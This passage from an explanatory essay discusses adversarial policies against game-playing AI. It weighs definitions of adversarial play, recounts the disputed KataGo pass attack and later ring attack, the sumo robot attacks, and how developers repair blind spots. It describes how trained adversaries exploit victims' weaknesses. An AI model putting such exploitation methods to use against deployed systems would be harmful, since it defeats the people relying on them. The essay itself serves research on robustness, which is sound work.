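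The definition based on training effort classifies the program that took less effort to train as adversarial, but Wang and colleagues said they would hesitate to call that case an attack. The definition is also hard to apply to people. An amateur might learn a trick opening in an evening but need years to learn the rest of the game, and it isn't obvious which length of time to count.

Applying the cycle definition requires results against third players, and few exist for the robots. The poker player would usually not meet this definition, because the restricted responses that won less from their targets held up well against other opponents. A player who used the full best response would change the first entry in that row to "yes" and might well complete a cycle too.

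Under the observation definition, every successful bluff in poker counts as adversarial play, which is odd. The opponent folds because it sees a raise, and the extra raises would gain nothing if it couldn't tell a raise from a call. The tripping blocker probably doesn't qualify, because a runner that couldn't see a body on the ground would still trip over it.

This test is hard to run in Go. Masking made sense for the runner because the original blocker affected it only through the runner's observations. But Go players compete for the same board they observe, and a program that couldn't see its opponent's stones would try to play on occupied points. Relaxing the definition to cover any win in which the victim misread the position would include the pass attack and the trick opening, but also wins that result from most ordinary mistakes in Go.

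The error definition works only when the players take turns and can see everything, so it has no clear meaning for the robots or for poker. A trick opening usually gives away only a little against the right reply. The constructed victim's opponent may give away nothing, because if the classifier recognises it after three moves, the game ends before that opponent has had time to play badly.

Mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board, is another awkward case for the error definition. It takes almost no knowledge of the game, yet while the symmetry lasts, the copied moves are roughly as good as the victim's own. According to Wang and colleagues, mirror Go occasionally beats programs but isn't a consistent weakness, because a program has many chances to play a good move that also breaks the symmetry.

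The cheaper program is marked "possibly" under regret because the formula for regret in zero-sum games adds the winner's own exploitability to its gain. If the program has a blind spot, as KataGo does, some opponent could beat it nearly every time. A victim that always loses to the program would then have close to the maximum possible regret, even if the program plays very well against other opponents.

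### A victim that resigns to one opponent

Gleave came up with his constructed victim when Filan asked how to measure how far a game departs from a simple ranking of players. He argued that the answer depends on both the game and the policies included, because anyone can create a cycle by adding a classifier to an optimal player. He didn't think self-play produces anything so contrived, but suspected that it has a milder version of the same effect, leaving a very small region of possible opponents that the victim never learned to handle.

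Suppose the classifier recognises the world champion instead of a weak player. The victim has the same fault, since it loses games it could have played properly. But the champion also beats everyone else, so there may be no third player to complete a cycle, and the champion's own errors are small. Two of the verdicts therefore change, although the fault differs only in whom it benefits.

The error definition therefore depends partly on the winner's general ability, as the cycle definition did for Kellin Pelrine's wins over KataGo. If the winner is a stronger player, neither definition can rule out a blind spot in the victim.

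### Did KataGo really lose?

All these verdicts depend on agreement about who won. Go scoring is disputed in the case of the pass attack, and if the attack doesn't count as a win, it meets only the definition based on intent.

When two people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning stones that could not avoid capture if play continued, and remove them before counting. If they can't agree, they play on or ask a referee. Programs need a rule that a computer can apply by itself. Under *Tromp-Taylor* rules, the standard for computer Go, every stone still on the board counts as alive.

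KataGo uses a slightly more lenient version, which removes stones inside the opponent's *pass-alive* territory before counting. The other side couldn't capture the stones around such territory even if their owner passed for the rest of the game. This is a much stricter test than a human player would use.

The attackers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, concedes that KataGo's prediction of a win was "in a way" justified, because KataGo could easily have captured most of the stones scattered through its territory.

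Many Go players thought this settled the matter. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one argued that KataGo had passed because it had correctly evaluated its position as winning and had nothing to gain by playing on. Another said he could just as well declare that five stones in a row wins, then beat KataGo at that. Several suspected that KataGo had trained under rules that removed dead stones, and that the attackers had tested it under rules that left them on the board.

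Pelrine, who had not yet joined the team, made the same objection in a Reddit thread that xutw21 had started about *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. He argued that the attack exploited a difference between the training and testing rules. Gleave answered that his team had used KataGo's own scoring unchanged. The disputed territory wasn't pass-alive, because the adversary could have captured the stones around it if KataGo had passed indefinitely.

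Pelrine pointed out that the adversary's corner wasn't pass-alive either. If neither side had any secure territory, KataGo should have won on White's bonus points. Gleave agreed that the corner wasn't pass-alive, but said it still counted as territory because it contained no white stones. With even one hopeless white stone there, the adversary would have lost the corner and the game. Pelrine then accepted that the attack was more than a rules exploit, and wondered whether KataGo had failed to learn what pass-alive means.

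According to Wang and colleagues' paper, KataGo trained under a random mixture of rules, and its network receives the current rules as an input. The rule set used in the experiments was the most common one in training. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that it made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 20% if you include rule sets whose differences shouldn't matter here. KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass earlier, to suit human opponents, but the experimenters had turned them off.

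On LessWrong, a member of the team added that KataGo would not have won the sample games under any area-scoring rules it had ever supported. The Go player who had said KataGo was right to pass withdrew his claim after looking up the definition of pass-alive.

### The rules, the victim or the training

The scoring rule helped the adversary, since KataGo would have won those games under the rules that people use. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo doesn't pass early when it uses search. It calculates that it would lose if its opponent passed too, so it plays on. The rules are the same with or without search, so the early pass was a mistake under the scoring rule KataGo was playing by.

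The network hadn't learned this, although it is trained to predict the outcome of the search and so should gradually learn what the search discovers. The team member on LessWrong therefore called the early pass a failure that KataGo "was trained to avoid". A commenter replied that training *could* have taught KataGo to avoid it, but that such positions may have been too rare for it to learn much.

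The same commenter compared KataGo to a driver on a road covered with realistic models of children, where one in a thousand is a real child. A tired driver might hit a real child, but nobody would redesign driving lessons around that road. In his view, training KataGo to resist the attack might weaken it elsewhere, or make it tedious to play against because it would hardly ever pass. He thought the early pass could be a bug or a feature, depending on what one wants KataGo to do.

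Wang and colleagues' hand-written rule against early passing barely affected KataGo's strength, which is some evidence against the first worry. But the rule introduced a new vulnerability. In a position called a *seki*, neither side wants to move first, because doing so loses stones. The original KataGo can pass, but a program that isn't allowed to pass may have to move first and lose stones.

The training goal may also have contributed. KataGo mainly maximises its chance of winning, so it has little reason to hold on to points it doesn't need. Pelrine suggested that it might have learned to give up spare territory, and then sometimes gives up territory it does need. Gleave thought this was quite possible, but their exchange didn't settle it. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that a stronger preference for points would help, because capturing stones that are already dead doesn't usually change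 the score.

The network's early pass is a mistake under the rules it was configured to follow. Whether it should be fixed depends on how people use the program. According to the LessWrong discussion, Wu wasn't worried, because the mistake occurs only in artificial positions and search removes it. He had reproduced the network's tendency to pass, but at first he couldn't get KataGo to pass early when it used even a small amount of search. His view was probably right for someone who plays ordinary games against KataGo with search.

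The later attack avoided the dispute altogether. If KataGo loses a large ring of stones, it is behind under any scoring system.

### A fall without contact

The sumo experiments involved a smaller rule change. The OpenAI team had counted a fall without contact as a tie. Gleave and colleagues dropped that rule, explaining that this allowed for attacks that work without contact. Because they penalised their adversary for ties, training under the old rule would not have favoured such attacks.

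Go players' complaint about KataGo fits these wrestlers better, because the sumo victims had trained under the old tie rule, while KataGo had trained under the same scoring rule it lost by. An unknown share of the kneeling adversary's wins would have been ties under the old rule. The victim usually fell while trying to tackle its opponent, so some falls may have followed contact, and those would have counted as wins under either rule. Rescoring the recorded matches under both rules would show how much the change mattered.

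In another respect, the sumo result is less open to dispute than the KataGo result. KataGo's pass was a sound move under human scoring, whereas a wrestler that falls over without being pushed has failed to keep its balance under any rules. The victims had probably also learned to avoid ties as well as losses, because the OpenAI team had trained them with a similar reward. The rule change affected what the adversary could gain from the fall much more than what the victim should have done.

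Nor do the main robot results depend on it. The blocker and the goalkeeper won under the ordinary rules of their games.

### The case for measuring only exploitability

One could avoid all these disputes by dropping the distinction. A developer deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how badly it can do. A crash is just as bad whether the other driver was brilliant or behaving absurdly. Exploitability measures the worst case, and it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, the resources used in training or the choice of a third player.

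It also doesn't require a general standard of good play, which some games may not have. Gleave wrote that no policy is strongest overall in the robot games. In a game like that, there may be no single answer to whether an adversary is "really" a strong player.

A critic on Twitter, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, seems to have had something like this in mind. He wrote that it was "textbook level material" that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable policies, and that researchers should stop rediscovering known facts. The Go team replied that a specialist in multi-agent systems might well not be surprised, but that most of the machine learning experts they had asked expected the attack to fail.

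The critic would have had a strong case if exploitability were all that mattered, and Wang and colleagues also assumed that KataGo had weak spots. But people were surprised by how severe its errors were. Another LessWrong commenter said of the later attack that the exploitability of self-play was no surprise in theory, but that such severe errors from such a strong network were surprising.

Exploitability is also a poor way to compare Go programs, for the reason Timbers and colleagues gave for chess. Gleave's constructed victim loses to only one opponent, yet it is as exploitable as a program that loses to everyone because it always resigns.

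That difference matters even for safety. Gleave told Filan that people wrongly assume his work is all about security. Ordinary opponents could also trigger these failures by accident, though he thought this was unlikely in any given case. The likelihood depends on how many kinds of behaviour trigger the failure, which exploitability doesn't measure. Developers who expect attackers should care most about the worst case, because an attacker will look for it, while those who expect only ordinary opponents also need to know how easily it could happen by accident.

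### What a developer would do differently

The practical argument for keeping the distinction is that it can help developers decide what to fix. An agent that loses to a better player probably needs more training or more search, but more of the same training may not help an agent that loses because of a blind spot. KataGo kept its weakness to rings through years of self-play and improved only when Wu added positions containing them.

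Go programs have had other blind spots. One of the first tactics a beginner learns is the *ladder*, a chase that runs diagonally across the board. At each step, the defender has only one way to escape and the attacker has only one way to continue. The outcome depends on which stones the chase runs into, perhaps dozens of moves later. Wang and colleagues report that many programs misjudge ladders even when they search thousands of positions. KataGo's developers solved this by writing separate code that works out ladders and passes the answer to the network. They did something similar to help it count liberties, and general advice to play better would not have suggested either repair.

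However, this kind of repair requires knowing about the problem. Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness to rings only after training an adversary that exploited it.

The type of flaw doesn't always predict the right repair, either. Some Go openings are so complicated that a player has to find several unusual moves just to avoid falling behind. KataGo's developers fixed its mistakes in these openings by adding a large collection of opening variations to its training, much as they later did with rings, even though strong humans make the same kind of mistake and more skill might seem to be the remedy. Wang and colleagues mention other mistakes that are harder to classify, and suggest that fixing those may have less to do with robustness than with building a stronger player.

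For the robots, the distinction helps a developer decide what the runner needs to learn. A runner that falls over at the sight of a contorted blocker needs to learn not to overreact to strange postures, while one that trips over the blocker needs to learn to step around it. The win rate alone wouldn't show which problem to work on, because the runner loses in both cases.

A developer can also find a blind spot without an adversary. Wang and colleagues built a Go position by hand in which Black can always win with a simple strategy. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two groups. Eventually all the groups join and surround a large white group. This is easy for a person, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because Black has to answer a long series of moves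 without a mistake. The opponent that beats Black is another copy of KataGo, which nobody trained to exploit the loser.
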